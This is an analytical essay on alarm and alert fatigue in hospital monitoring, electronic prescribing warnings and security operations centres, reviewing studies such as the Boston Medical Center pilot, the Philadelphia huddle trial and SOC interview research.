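### New default settings at Boston Medical Center

The best-known project took place on a cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center, and Whalen and colleagues published its results in 2014. ECRI, an American organisation that advises hospitals on the safety of medical technology, describes the project in detail in *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*. Before the project, a high or low heart rate set off a "warning" alarm that stopped by itself when the rate returned to normal. Nurses told the hospital's task force that they often waited for the alarm to stop or for a less busy colleague to respond. Nobody dealt with the cause, so the same alarm kept coming back.

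For six weeks, the unit followed a rule that every audible alarm required immediate action. The task force made these changes:

- It lowered the low heart rate limit from 50 to 45 beats a minute and raised the high limit from 120 to 130.
- It turned some warnings into silent messages on the screen.
- It raised heart rate alarms to "crisis" level, so a nurse had to look at each one and act on it.
- It let nurses adjust the limits for a patient at once if a second nurse agreed, and get the physician's order afterwards.
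- It had nurses change the electrodes every 24 hours.

The task force also added an audible alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*. Even so, audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, or from one every seven seconds to about one a minute.

Making an alarm more urgent can reduce the number of alarms. A nurse loses nothing by ignoring an alarm that stops by itself, but if she has to respond every time, she has a good reason to replace the loose electrode or correct the limit. One correction can prevent thousands of alarms, as the San Francisco patient with more than 15,000 heart rate alarms shows. It isn't clear how much this contributed to the project's results, because the task force widened the limits and silenced some warnings at the same time. Part of the drop came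 from those silenced warnings, which the monitors still displayed.

ECRI's *HD Achievement Award Boston Medical* reports that telemetry alarms across all 310 beds fell by 60% when the hospital extended the new settings to its nine other telemetry units. The pilot unit's drop may have been larger because it had more room to improve or because its staff had more support. The task force then noticed that a fast heart rate could set off two crisis alarms with much the same meaning, "high heart rate" and "tachycardia". It reduced the tachycardia alarm to the lowest alert level but still recorded it in the patient's alarm history, and crisis alarms fell by 41%. This is probably one of the safest ways to remove an alarm, because another alarm still sounds for the same event.

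The hospital reported no harm to patients from the pilot. In its own application for an award, it later stated that its telemetry units had not had a single incident report or "code blue" (an emergency call for a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped) since then. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody in 310 monitored beds had a cardiac arrest for roughly two years, which is hard to believe. The hospital probably meant that it had linked no such emergency to the alarm changes. The pilot had no control group and lasted only six weeks, too short to detect a small rise in rare emergencies.

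### Limits for individual patients and the Philadelphia trial

Hospitals can also set alarm limits for each patient. A few patients produce most of the alarms, and widening the default limits enough to quiet their monitors would also reduce the warning that staff get about everyone else. Individual limits avoid this problem, but someone has to find the patients with the most alarms and decide what to change.

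*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, by Bonafide, Localio and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a cluster randomized trial on eight wards that already held safety huddles, which are short daily meetings of nurses and doctors. The researchers paired similar wards and tossed a coin to decide which ward in each pair would discuss alarms in its huddles. On weekdays, they gave the nurse leading the huddle a sheet on up to four patients with the most high-priority alarms in the previous four hours. The sheet listed each patient's alarms and settings and included a script for discussing what to change.

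The huddles did not make the wards quieter. This table compares them with three projects that had no randomized control group:

| Setting | Alarms before | Alarms after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston cardiology unit, new defaults | 87,823 a week | 9,967 a week | −89% |
| Children's ward, several changes | 180 per patient-day | 40 per patient-day | −78% |
| Adult intensive care, nightly alarm round | 168 per patient-day | 84 per patient-day | −50% |
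| Philadelphia wards with alarm huddles | 46 per patient-day | 52 per patient-day | +13% |
| Philadelphia control wards | 77 per patient-day | 85 per patient-day | +10% |

After adjusting for changes on the control wards, Bonafide and colleagues estimated that the huddles reduced alarms by 2 per patient-day, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 7 fewer to 6 more.

The researchers also compared alarms in the 24 hours before and after the huddle for patients who had recently had many alarms:

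| Patients | Change in alarms per patient-day |
|---|---|
| On control wards | −49 |
| On huddle wards, but not discussed | −14 |
| Discussed, no change made | −54 |
| Discussed, change made | −168 |

Patients on the control wards had 49 fewer alarms per day, even though staff had not discussed these patients in a huddle. The researchers had picked patients who were having many alarms, and such patients tend to have fewer the next day whatever anyone does. Without a control group, this drop would have looked like an effect of the huddle. When staff discussed a patient but changed nothing, alarms fell no more than on the control wards. When they did make a change, alarms fell by 119 more per day than on the control wards.

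Even the figure of 119 may overstate the benefit of better settings. The coin toss decided which wards held alarm huddles, but staff chose which patients' monitoring to change. In about a third of the cases where they agreed on a change, they ended monitoring altogether. Those children could no longer set off alarms, but children whose monitoring ends are usually recovering, so many would have had fewer alarms anyway. An earlier study, *Impact of a Safety Huddle–Based Intervention on Monitor Alarm Rates* (2017), had similar results in a children's intensive care unit, where patients discussed in huddles had 116 fewer alarms per day than controls. But its researchers did not assign patients at random either.

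Huddles helped individual children but did not make the wards quieter, because each ward discussed an average of only 0.85 patients a day. Bonafide and colleagues gave the example of a ward with 20 patients and 1,200 alarms a day. Staff made changes for about 60% of the patients they discussed, so the expected reduction is 0.85 × 0.60 × 119, or about 61 alarms a day. That is only 5% of the total, and newly admitted patients with many alarms could easily offset it. To halve the alarms at the same rate, staff would have to discuss more than eight patients every day, and they would soon run out of patients with that many alarms to eliminate.

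So the trial doesn't show that the other projects were mistaken. A cardiology unit that changed its default settings probably won't go back to 78,000 alarms a week when new patients arrive, because the new settings will apply to them too. Bonafide and colleagues recommend starting with default limits and delays, and using huddles for the patients who still have many alarms. Still, the trial shows how much alarm counts can fall without any intervention, which is a good reason to distrust small improvements in uncontrolled projects.

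### Central monitoring and software that filters alarms

Some hospitals employ staff to watch monitors from a central room. Cleveland Clinic has an off-site unit that provides a second watch, day and night, over telemetry patients at its main campus and several regional hospitals. These staff can examine a trace without leaving another patient and dismiss an alarm plainly caused by movement, but they can't see the patient and depend on a nurse to go to the bedside. *Interventions to Decrease Overuse of Cardiac Monitoring (Telemetry)* credits off-site monitoring with improving outcomes by detecting abnormal rhythms early, citing a study by Cantillon's group.

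Central monitoring sends alarms to someone in a central room instead of eliminating them. That person spends a whole shift looking for rare emergencies among many harmless traces, and people in laboratory searches miss the most targets under these conditions. A hospital could therefore relieve its nurses but create the same problem for the staff in the central room.

Software could do some of this sorting. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 69 publications on such systems. Most aim to remove technically false alarms. For instance, if the heart trace goes flat but the blood pressure signal still shows a regular pulse, the heart hasn't stopped and the program can silence the alarm. Many programs first rate the quality of each signal to decide which one to trust.

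A public competition in 2015 strongly influenced this research. Its organisers released 750 recordings of the minutes around an alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm, and kept 500 more to test the entries. This made it easy to compare programs, but it also drew researchers towards the problem the data covered, which was telling false alarms from true ones. Chromik and colleagues found no system that could tell whether a true alarm required action, which is harder because nothing is wrong with the signal.

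Chromik and colleagues found that programs can identify many false alarms in stored recordings, but their review has little evidence on whether nurses would respond better with such a program on their ward. They found no standard measure of alarm fatigue. Only eight publications included any test with users, and the tests that reported a sample size had 9 to 15 participants. These findings don't support their conclusion that there is strong evidence that software can relieve alarm fatigue.

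### Faster responses and fewer harmed patients

The evidence that nurses respond faster after alarms are reduced is weak. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, James Piepenbrink, the hospital's head of clinical engineering, says staff responded more to the remaining alarms because all of them now required action. His account is consistent with nurses having learned to discount unreliable alarms. But it is the impression of someone who helped run the project, and staff had also been told to respond at once.

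*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, a controlled study from 2026, found that nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits and switched off unnecessary measurements more often than nurses on control units. They also had fewer repeated alarms and faster response times than before. However, response times were compared only before and after within the group that used the tool, so that result has the same weakness as the uncontrolled projects.

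Nurses may also feel just as worn down after alarms decrease. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings in an intensive care unit and gave the nurses standard training, but this was not enough to improve their alarm fatigue. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study by Bi's group in which training that included individual alarm limits did reduce fatigue, as well as false alarms. When other researchers pooled seven studies of remedies, the reduction in nurses' fatigue was not statistically significant.

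Recent reviews have not settled how well these efforts work. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) covers only nine studies, including quality improvement projects, surveys and interviews. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (2026), Ong, Vidanes and colleagues found no proof that combined programmes work better than single remedies, and little direct evidence about patient safety. They also doubt that the gains last. In one programme to reduce noise in three German intensive care units, sound levels fell modestly, and the improvement had weakened by the later follow-up.

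The most encouraging figures on patient harm come from a ward in the review by Paine and colleagues. The hospital began to monitor every patient's oxygen, with wide alarm limits and a delay that kept alarms to about four per patient-day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. A comparison with other wards over the same period makes the result more credible. But the hospital had added monitoring, so patients probably benefited because staff detected problems they would previously have missed. The study suggests that careful settings let hospitals monitor more patients without overwhelming nurses, but it can't show that removing alarms from patients who already have monitors saves lives.

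### When a silenced alarm was real

Any remedy that silences alarms by rule will eventually silence a real one. Suppose a program that removes 80% of false alarms and 2% of true ones were applied to the 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms recorded in one month in San Francisco. It would silence about 2,687 false alarms and 10 true ones, raising the share of true alarms from 13% to 42%. But 12 of the true alarms were for long, life-threatening episodes. If the program's mistakes fell on true alarms at random, it would silence an alarm for such an episode about every four months.

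Silencing some true alarms may be acceptable if nurses respond sufficiently better to the rest. For example, if nurses now respond in time to 90% of true alarms and the program silences 2% of them, nurses would have to respond in time to at least about 91.8% of the remainder for patients to be no worse off (0.90 ÷ 0.98). That small improvement may well be achievable. But a hospital can't make this calculation without measuring both the true alarms lost and the change in response, and most projects have measured neither.

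Only five of the eight studies in the review by Paine and colleagues checked safety. Researchers usually looked for cardiac arrests, emergency calls or transfers to intensive care after the change. In the Philadelphia trial, the researchers searched the hospital's emergency database every week for patients discussed in the huddles, and read the records of any who had needed help. They found no cardiac arrests and 26 calls to the rapid response team, and judged that none of the calls had resulted from the changes.

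This is only somewhat reassuring. Staff carried out changes after 346 discussions, and something that has not happened in 346 cases could still have a true rate as high as about 1 in 115, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. It is also hard to tell from a record whether an earlier alarm would have prevented an emergency. The recovery room trial detected harm because the researchers measured patients' oxygen in both groups instead of waiting for an emergency. Projects that reported no harm without looking so closely may have missed it.

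### The National Patient Safety Goal

The Joint Commission announced its National Patient Safety Goal on alarms in 2013. Accredited hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority and identify the most important alarms to manage. By 2016, they also had to have policies and procedures for managing them. The goal set no target for the number of alarms or for response times, so a hospital could comply without reducing its alarms.

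The goal did lead some hospitals to act. The intensive care unit that later lowered its oxygen limit to 88% began trying to reduce alarms when the Joint Commission announced it. The goal's effect on patients is much harder to establish, because it applied to all accredited hospitals at once, which left no obvious control group, and because reports of alarm-related deaths are too incomplete to show whether such deaths became less common. At the Philadelphia hospital, which had been preparing for the goal, alarms on the four control wards rose from 77 to 85 per patient-day between the summer of 2015 and early 2016. This shows that alarms could keep increasing even at a hospital that was working on the problem, though four wards can't represent the country.

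## Prescribing warnings that clinicians override

A nurse can leave an alarm for a colleague to answer, but a doctor who gets a warning while ordering a drug by computer must change the order or dismiss the warning before she can continue. The software logs each response, so researchers can count overrides across hundreds of thousands of orders, but the log doesn't show whether the doctor read the warning first.

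### How prescribing software decides to warn

When a doctor enters a drug order, the software checks the drug against the allergies in the patient's record and a database of known drug interactions. It also checks the dose against limits that may depend on weight, age or kidney function. If it finds a possible problem, it shows a warning. To override the warning, the doctor often has to pick a reason, such as "will monitor", from a list.

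Drug interaction databases list many interactions, and their compilers disagree about which ones to include. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026), one database flagged 766 possible interactions in 130 prescriptions and another flagged 1,172 in the same ones. For about two thirds of the 766, the advice was just to monitor the patient; for only 30 (4%), it was to avoid the combination.

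The rules also leave out much that a doctor knows about the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) examined false alerts at a large teaching hospital. Some occurred because the software checked for interacting drugs over too long a period, and others because it ignored test results such as the QTc interval, a heart-trace measurement that helps show whether a drug is likely to disturb the heart's rhythm. Orders for two kinds of blood thinner together accounted for half of the most severe alerts. Doctors often switch patients from one to the other, so many of those alerts may have been for patients who never took both at once.

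*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that nearly a third of the drug alerts a typical clinician received had already appeared for the same patient in the same year. Software developers have little reason to remove these repeats. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the American government's patient safety network, cites a commentary on developers' fear of being held liable if a patient came to harm without a warning. An extra warning also adds almost no work for the developer, since the doctor has to read it.

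### How often clinicians override warnings

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the early studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found a similar range, 46% to 96%, when they reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reported that doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Prescribers override severe warnings almost as often. At the teaching hospital with the blood thinner alerts, they overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts classed as "very severe".

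The range is wide partly because the studies cover different kinds of alert, but the setting matters too. In one study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. Overload may explain the difference, since emergency doctors have less time. But they also give many drugs only once, under observation, so an interaction that matters over weeks of treatment may not matter there.

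### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took the antibiotic Septra, and the right dose was one 160 mg pill, but he swallowed 38.5 times that amount. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the university, later wrote a book centred on the case, and *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) summarises what went wrong.

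The resident, a doctor in training, had first entered the order in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist asked her to change it so that the dose would be 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the software kept the earlier unit, so the order became 160 mg per kilogram. The total came to about 6,160 mg, which implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg.

The record system had alerts intended to catch errors of this kind. PSNet attributes the overdose in large part to advice the resident got from colleagues to "just ignore the alerts". That advice was sound for most of the alerts she would see. One such conversation can teach a new doctor to discount alerts before she has any experience of them.

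The system required a pharmacist to check the order, and the order passed, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). A robot then prepared it, so nobody in the pharmacy handled a pile of pills that would have looked absurd.

The nurse who gave the boy the overdose was the last person who could have stopped it. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know. When she scanned the barcode on the first pill, the screen confirmed a dose of 39 pills. She thought the boy might be in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he took them all. The Hospitalist's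 *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) recounts that he later became anxious and confused, felt numb all over, and then had a major seizure. He recovered.

A barcode scan compares the pill with the order, so it could only confirm the mistaken dose. The nurse had no warning to dismiss. She doubted the dose but trusted the computer over her own judgment, which is close to the opposite of alarm fatigue. Ignored alerts contributed when the resident placed the order, and perhaps again in the pharmacy. But the error itself came from the default unit, and the robot, the scan and the lack of anyone free to ask all helped it reach the patient.

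PSNet describes a similar case involving phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. A resident overrode a dose alert, and the patient was temporarily poisoned. The hospital then changed the order form's default from three doses a day to one, a fix that works even if no doctor reads the alert.

### Overload against desensitization

Clinicians may ignore warnings because they receive too many or because they have seen the same one too often, and single cases can't show which explanation holds in general. Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders.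 Most of the evidence comes from the reminders, because acceptance of the drug alerts was below 1% and could hardly fall further.

To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians with one another. Those who saw more patients or had more visits did not accept fewer reminders. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

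If the 30% figure held for every clinician, clinics would get the most reminders accepted by showing about three per visit. Adding a fourth would reduce acceptance of the other three enough to lower the total. The median clinician already received 3.2. However, the 30% figure comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who received more drug alerts per visit, by contrast, accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this, and such a difference could also distort the 30% figure.

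To test desensitization, the researchers tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders that the network introduced during the study. If repetition wore down the response, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 followed that pattern, and many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and three had no clear trend.

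Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating Alert Fatigue over Time to EHR-Based Clinical Trial Alerts*, did find a decline in responses to an alert that told doctors a patient might qualify for a clinical trial. *Physicians' perceptions of an electronic health record-based clinical trial alert approach* describes an earlier alert of this type, which let doctors refer the patient to the trial's coordinator or ignore the message. In Embi and Leonard's study, responses fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, according to Ancker and colleagues. (They also give the decline as roughly 2.7% a week, but a steady fall at that rate would have ended near 19%.) The data came from a randomized trial, but researchers can't randomize the passage of time, so other things may have changed over those weeks.

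A busy doctor who responds to a trial alert is doing researchers a favour and can become less willing over time, whereas a vaccine reminder concerns the clinician's own job. Acceptance among the New York clinicians also had less room to fall. They received more than 4,000 reminders a year, in a record system that the network had used since 2003, and may have stopped paying much attention to reminders long before any of the six appeared. Ancker and colleagues accept that heavy exposure could have hidden an effect. A drop proportional to the one Embi and Leonard found would have taken acceptance from 19% to about 14%, which would be easy to miss in the monthly figures of 46 clinicians.

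Trial referrals may have declined because doctors refer the suitable patients first, rather than because they become desensitized. Later alerts would then increasingly concern patients they have already considered and rejected. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026) describes a heart failure trial that recruited through alerts. The patients who joined had triggered a median of two alerts beforehand, while the median for all patients was 12 early in the trial and 6 after a protocol change. So most of the alerts a doctor saw were probably for patients whom a colleague had already passed over.

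The finding on repeats also doesn't support overload as clearly as Ancker and colleagues suggest. They count repeats as uninformative alerts that add to the burden, but desensitization also requires repetition. A clinician who had overridden a drug alert once overrode later alerts for that patient 99.9% of the time, compared with 58% if she had accepted the first. She may have made up her mind about that patient and seen no reason to change it, but the log would look the same if she had stopped noticing the familiar alert.

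### When an override is right

Accepting a warning is often the wrong decision, though these studies count it as a success. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) found that only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, so a doctor who overrode them all without reading them would have been right about the other ten.

Nanji and colleagues (2018) had reviewers judge whether overrides were appropriate at a teaching hospital with nearly 800 beds, where clinicians overrode almost 340,000 alerts over three years. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that this was nearly three quarters of all alerts, and that 40% of the overrides were inappropriate. (Poly and colleagues list the override rate as 46%, without explaining the difference.) The reviewers approved of 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for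 allergy alerts and 62% for drug-interaction alerts, but rejected most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age. PSNet cautions that the hospital used an older system it had designed itself, so the figures may not apply to commercial software.

Combining the two percentages gives the share of all alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed. The table shows this share for Nanji's inpatient study and four others. The outpatient figures, based on 157,000 alerts in the Boston area, come from Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. The kidney figures come from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), and the other two rows come from Poly and colleagues.

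| Alerts | Override rate | Overrides that reviewers thought right | Share of all alerts wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 29% | 55% |
| All kinds, inpatients | about 75% | 60% | about 30% |
| All kinds, outpatients | 52% | 53% | 24% |
| Doses, duplicates and interactions, one academic hospital | 96% | 85% | 15% |
| Dose limits, intensive care | 93% | 89% | 10% |

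Clinicians in the two studies with the highest override rates wrongly dismissed the smallest share of alerts. These shares are rough estimates, because reviewers usually judge only a sample of overrides (289 in the kidney study), but the differences are large. A hospital that used override rates to decide which department to retrain could easily choose the wrong one.

The reviewers' verdicts are also less reliable than they look. Poly and colleagues list two outpatient studies of interaction alerts covering the same three years, one of which rated 12% of the overrides appropriate and the other 68%. Raters within each team agreed closely, so the teams must have applied different standards or sampled very different alerts. Still, inappropriate overrides do seem to matter, since all five studies in the review that looked for harm reported more adverse drug events after them.

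Even a reliable count of wrong overrides would not measure fatigue. A prescriber may wrongly override an alert because she doesn't know that a drug needs a lower dose in kidney disease, and a doctor who has stopped reading alerts will make few wrong overrides if nearly all of them are useless. In the kidney study, prescribers who had received more than 20 of the alerts studied overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. The higher rate could be a sign of fatigue, but overrides by the heaviest overriders were only slightly less likely to be appropriate than other people's.

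A better measure would be the prescriber's sensitivity (d′), calculated by comparing how often she overrides alerts that matter with how often she overrides alerts that don't. Asking her how tired she is of alerts won't reveal her sensitivity. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) felt no alert fatigue because staff had no effective alerts and so didn't rely on them.

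Results from the teaching hospital with the very severe alerts hint at what such a comparison might find. Its pharmacists reviewed overrides and made a recommendation in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. They had accepted only about 12% of the software's own alerts. The prescribers' willingness to change an order once someone had checked that the problem was real fits discounting better than numbness, although a colleague is also harder to ignore than an on-screen alert.

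### Grading and removing warnings

If most warnings deserve an override, one remedy is to make the few important ones look different. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one hospital graded its warnings by severity. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that clinicians accepted the most severe warnings 100% of the time at the hospital with graded warnings and 34% of the time at the other.

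The 100% figure is suspicious because some systems use a "hard stop", which doesn't let the doctor continue with the order. If the graded hospital used hard stops for its most severe warnings, doctors had to accept those warnings, and the figure doesn't show whether they paid attention. Hard stops may still be worth having for combinations that no patient should ever receive, but a wrong one blocks a treatment that the patient needs. The comparison also involved only two hospitals, which could have differed in many other ways.

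Hospitals can also remove useless warnings, as they have done with monitor alarms. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of interaction alerts before staff removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen this much without any change in the pharmacists' behavior. Suppose they overrode 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital then removed 50 of those 93. They would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. To show that removing alerts restores attention, a hospital would have to find that staff accepted the remaining alerts more often than they had accepted those same alerts before.

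Starting with very few warnings seems more promising. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024), a pilot trial of alerts about one class of blood thinner, used only alerts that reflected a clear consensus on how to prescribe. Prescribers changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts, or 34%, even though most of them presumably dismissed other alerts all day. The pilot was too small to show whether patients benefited, and the response might fade as the alerts become familiar.

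Another approach is to send different alerts to prescribers and pharmacists. A systematic review summarised by PSNet found that this was the most successful way to reduce alert fatigue. The American veterans' health system combined several such changes with training for its primary care doctors, which slightly reduced the number of alerts.

Some developers now use machine learning to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber has responded in the past. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that this approach, graded alerts, and rules that make doctors justify an override have all proved feasible at single sites. But a program trained on overrides will hide the alerts a doctor tends to dismiss, even if she was wrong to dismiss them. In the kidney study, it would have suppressed many alerts for the prescribers who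 overrode most often, although reviewers thought most of the overrides were mistakes. Harm to patients is a safer guide to which alerts to suppress. Researchers in a project described by PSNet identified antibiotic overdoses, many of which had reached patients and caused symptoms, and used them to decide which dose alerts to refine and which to drop.

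## Alerts in security operations centres

A prescribing warning stops the doctor until she responds, but a security analyst can leave an alert in the queue and carry on with other work. Unlike nurses and doctors, the analyst also faces attackers who try to make their activity look like the harmless events that set off most of her alerts.

### From detection rule to escalation

Most alerts begin with a rule that describes something suspicious. An intrusion detection system compares network traffic, or activity on one computer, with a library of signatures (patterns typical of known attacks) and raises an alert when it finds a match. A second program, the security information and event management (SIEM) system, collects these alerts together with ordinary logs from servers and firewalls. It searches them for combinations that the SOC's staff have specified in "correlation rules". A rule might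 link a virus warning on a laptop to an unusual login from the same laptop an hour later. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises another alert and gives it a priority.

A first-line analyst then decides whether the alert points to an attack. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found much the same process at all the SOCs they studied. The analyst asks what the machine is for, what was running on it and whether the activity is still going on, often following a written playbook. If she is worried, she escalates the alert to a second-line analyst, who investigates further. Many organisations hire an outside company to do the monitoring. A lead analyst at one such company said the team could only notify the customer and had no authority to cut a connection.

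An alert can get lost at any of these steps. The SIEM may never show it because no correlation rule uses it, or its priority may be so low that nobody opens it before the shift ends. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts with too many alerts may write rules that suppress a whole type of alert, or skim the queue by severity. Whoever receives an escalated alert may do nothing about it. Some of these failures can happen without fatigue, since a rested analyst can also write a suppression rule that closes alerts unread for years.

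In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, the respondents who reported more than 100,000 alerts a day worked at large organisations with fewer than 20 analysts. Even if 20 analysts worked every day, each would receive more than 5,000 alerts, or about one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift. Software therefore has to combine or discard most alerts before analysts see the rest.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

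Twenty people who worked in SOCs answered that survey. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But six agreed that intrusion detection systems were inadequate at detecting attacks, while seven disagreed. It seemed odd that more people didn't call the systems inadequate, given how many reported frequent false positives.

Alahmadi and colleagues then interviewed 21 staff from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. One lead analyst said that 99% of the alerts were false positives, which gave the paper its title. However, many of the alerts that people complained about were correct. An incident responder called these "benign triggers", meaning that the rule correctly matches the activity it describes, but the activity has a legitimate business purpose. Outdated versions of Java are a common example. A signature correctly reports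 that a computer runs a vulnerable version, but analysts don't need to act because the company already knows this and has chosen to keep the old version, perhaps for another program that needs it.

Other alerts were plainly false. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name included the words "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The SOC couldn't turn off the signature that triggered these alerts, because it might also catch a real attack.

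A more accurate detector would stop the furniture alerts but not the Java alerts, because the Java detections are correct. This difference also makes published rates hard to compare. Two people could report positive predictive values of 1% and 90% for the same queue if only one of them counted benign triggers as true. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect that this vagueness helps explain why *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. That paper also found that managers and analysts disagreed with each other, so the result may depend on which group is asked.

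Real attacks are rare under any definition. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 1 in 10,000 alerts was linked to a true attack, far fewer than the 1 in 22 in the earlier worked example. An analyst who opened 50 randomly chosen alerts a day would come across one linked to an attack about every 200 working days.

### Why analysts close alerts quickly

The people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed reported four main faults in their alerts. Vendors wrote signatures too broadly in trying to catch every variant of an attack. Staff couldn't adapt some tools to their own network. Many tools gave no usable reason for an alert because the vendor kept the detection logic secret. The alerts also lacked context about the network and the business.

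These complaints were about particular sources of alerts. The incident responder who described benign triggers had little respect for a tool that gave no reason for its alerts, but a lot for alerts that combined evidence from several systems. Others trusted the correlation rules they had written for their own network. This selective trust fits learned discounting better than numbness, but the evidence is opinions from interviews. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking alerts can lead to desensitization, but they did not measure how quickly or how well anyone responded.

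Lack of context can cause mistakes even when the analyst is alert. One analyst investigated a sudden absence of traffic on Fridays before realising that the customer's office was closed that day. Another team investigated a large flow of data to an outside company before learning that its customer had just bought that company. Analysts who protect classified networks may never be allowed to see a diagram of them. In signal detection theory, this lack of information lowers an analyst's sensitivity (d′), and rest won't raise it.

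Pressure from employers and customers also affects which alerts analysts close. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, and a hard alert closed after two minutes counts as much as one closed after 40. Analysts at outside companies can have the opposite incentive. An engineer at one such company said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alert to the customer, so they reported many to be safe. That protects the analyst from blame for a miss, but it passes false alerts to the customer's staff, who may then learn to discount whatever the company sends.

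Sundaramurthy and colleagues did anthropological fieldwork at three SOCs in educational institutions and developed a model of how analysts burn out. According to Alahmadi and colleagues' summary of the model, analysts burn out because of management, including how managers assess performance, rather than because of false alerts. If this is right, an SOC could halve its false alerts and still have exhausted analysts, and an analyst's exhaustion would not prove that alerts caused it.

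Some inattention may be deliberate. Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025), in *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness*, interviewed 12 analysts from five SOCs about alert fatigue. The analysts coped with demanding work by alternating between paying careful attention and working almost automatically, which Soliman and colleagues call "mindful balancing". Done well, this saves effort for the alerts that need it, but analysts have to recognise those alerts while paying little attention.

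In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC alerts from that SOC, and asked them to judge whether each alert was real or false and explain why. The employees judged correctly in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct reason.

The 83% means little without knowing how many of the alerts were real, because someone who called every alert false would also score well if few of them were. The poor explanations are more interesting because they could reflect either expertise or inattention. Experts often recognise a familiar pattern without being able to say how, and more than half of respondents to the Oxford survey by Alahmadi and colleagues said they relied on experience and intuition to detect attacks. An analyst who has closed the same alert a hundred times and no longer reads it would also be right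 most of the time and struggle to explain why. The difference would show only when a real attack set off the familiar alert, because the inattentive analyst would close it as usual.

The most direct evidence of habituation to security warnings comes from computer users. Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain imaging and a field experiment to study how people respond to repeated security warnings. People responded less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warning's appearance changed, as habituation predicts. It is less clear how much of this applies to analysts, because judging alerts is their job, whereas a warning interrupts a user who wants to do something else. Analysts also probably depend on a consistent layout to read alerts quickly, so constantly changing it could do more harm than good.

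### Target and 3CX

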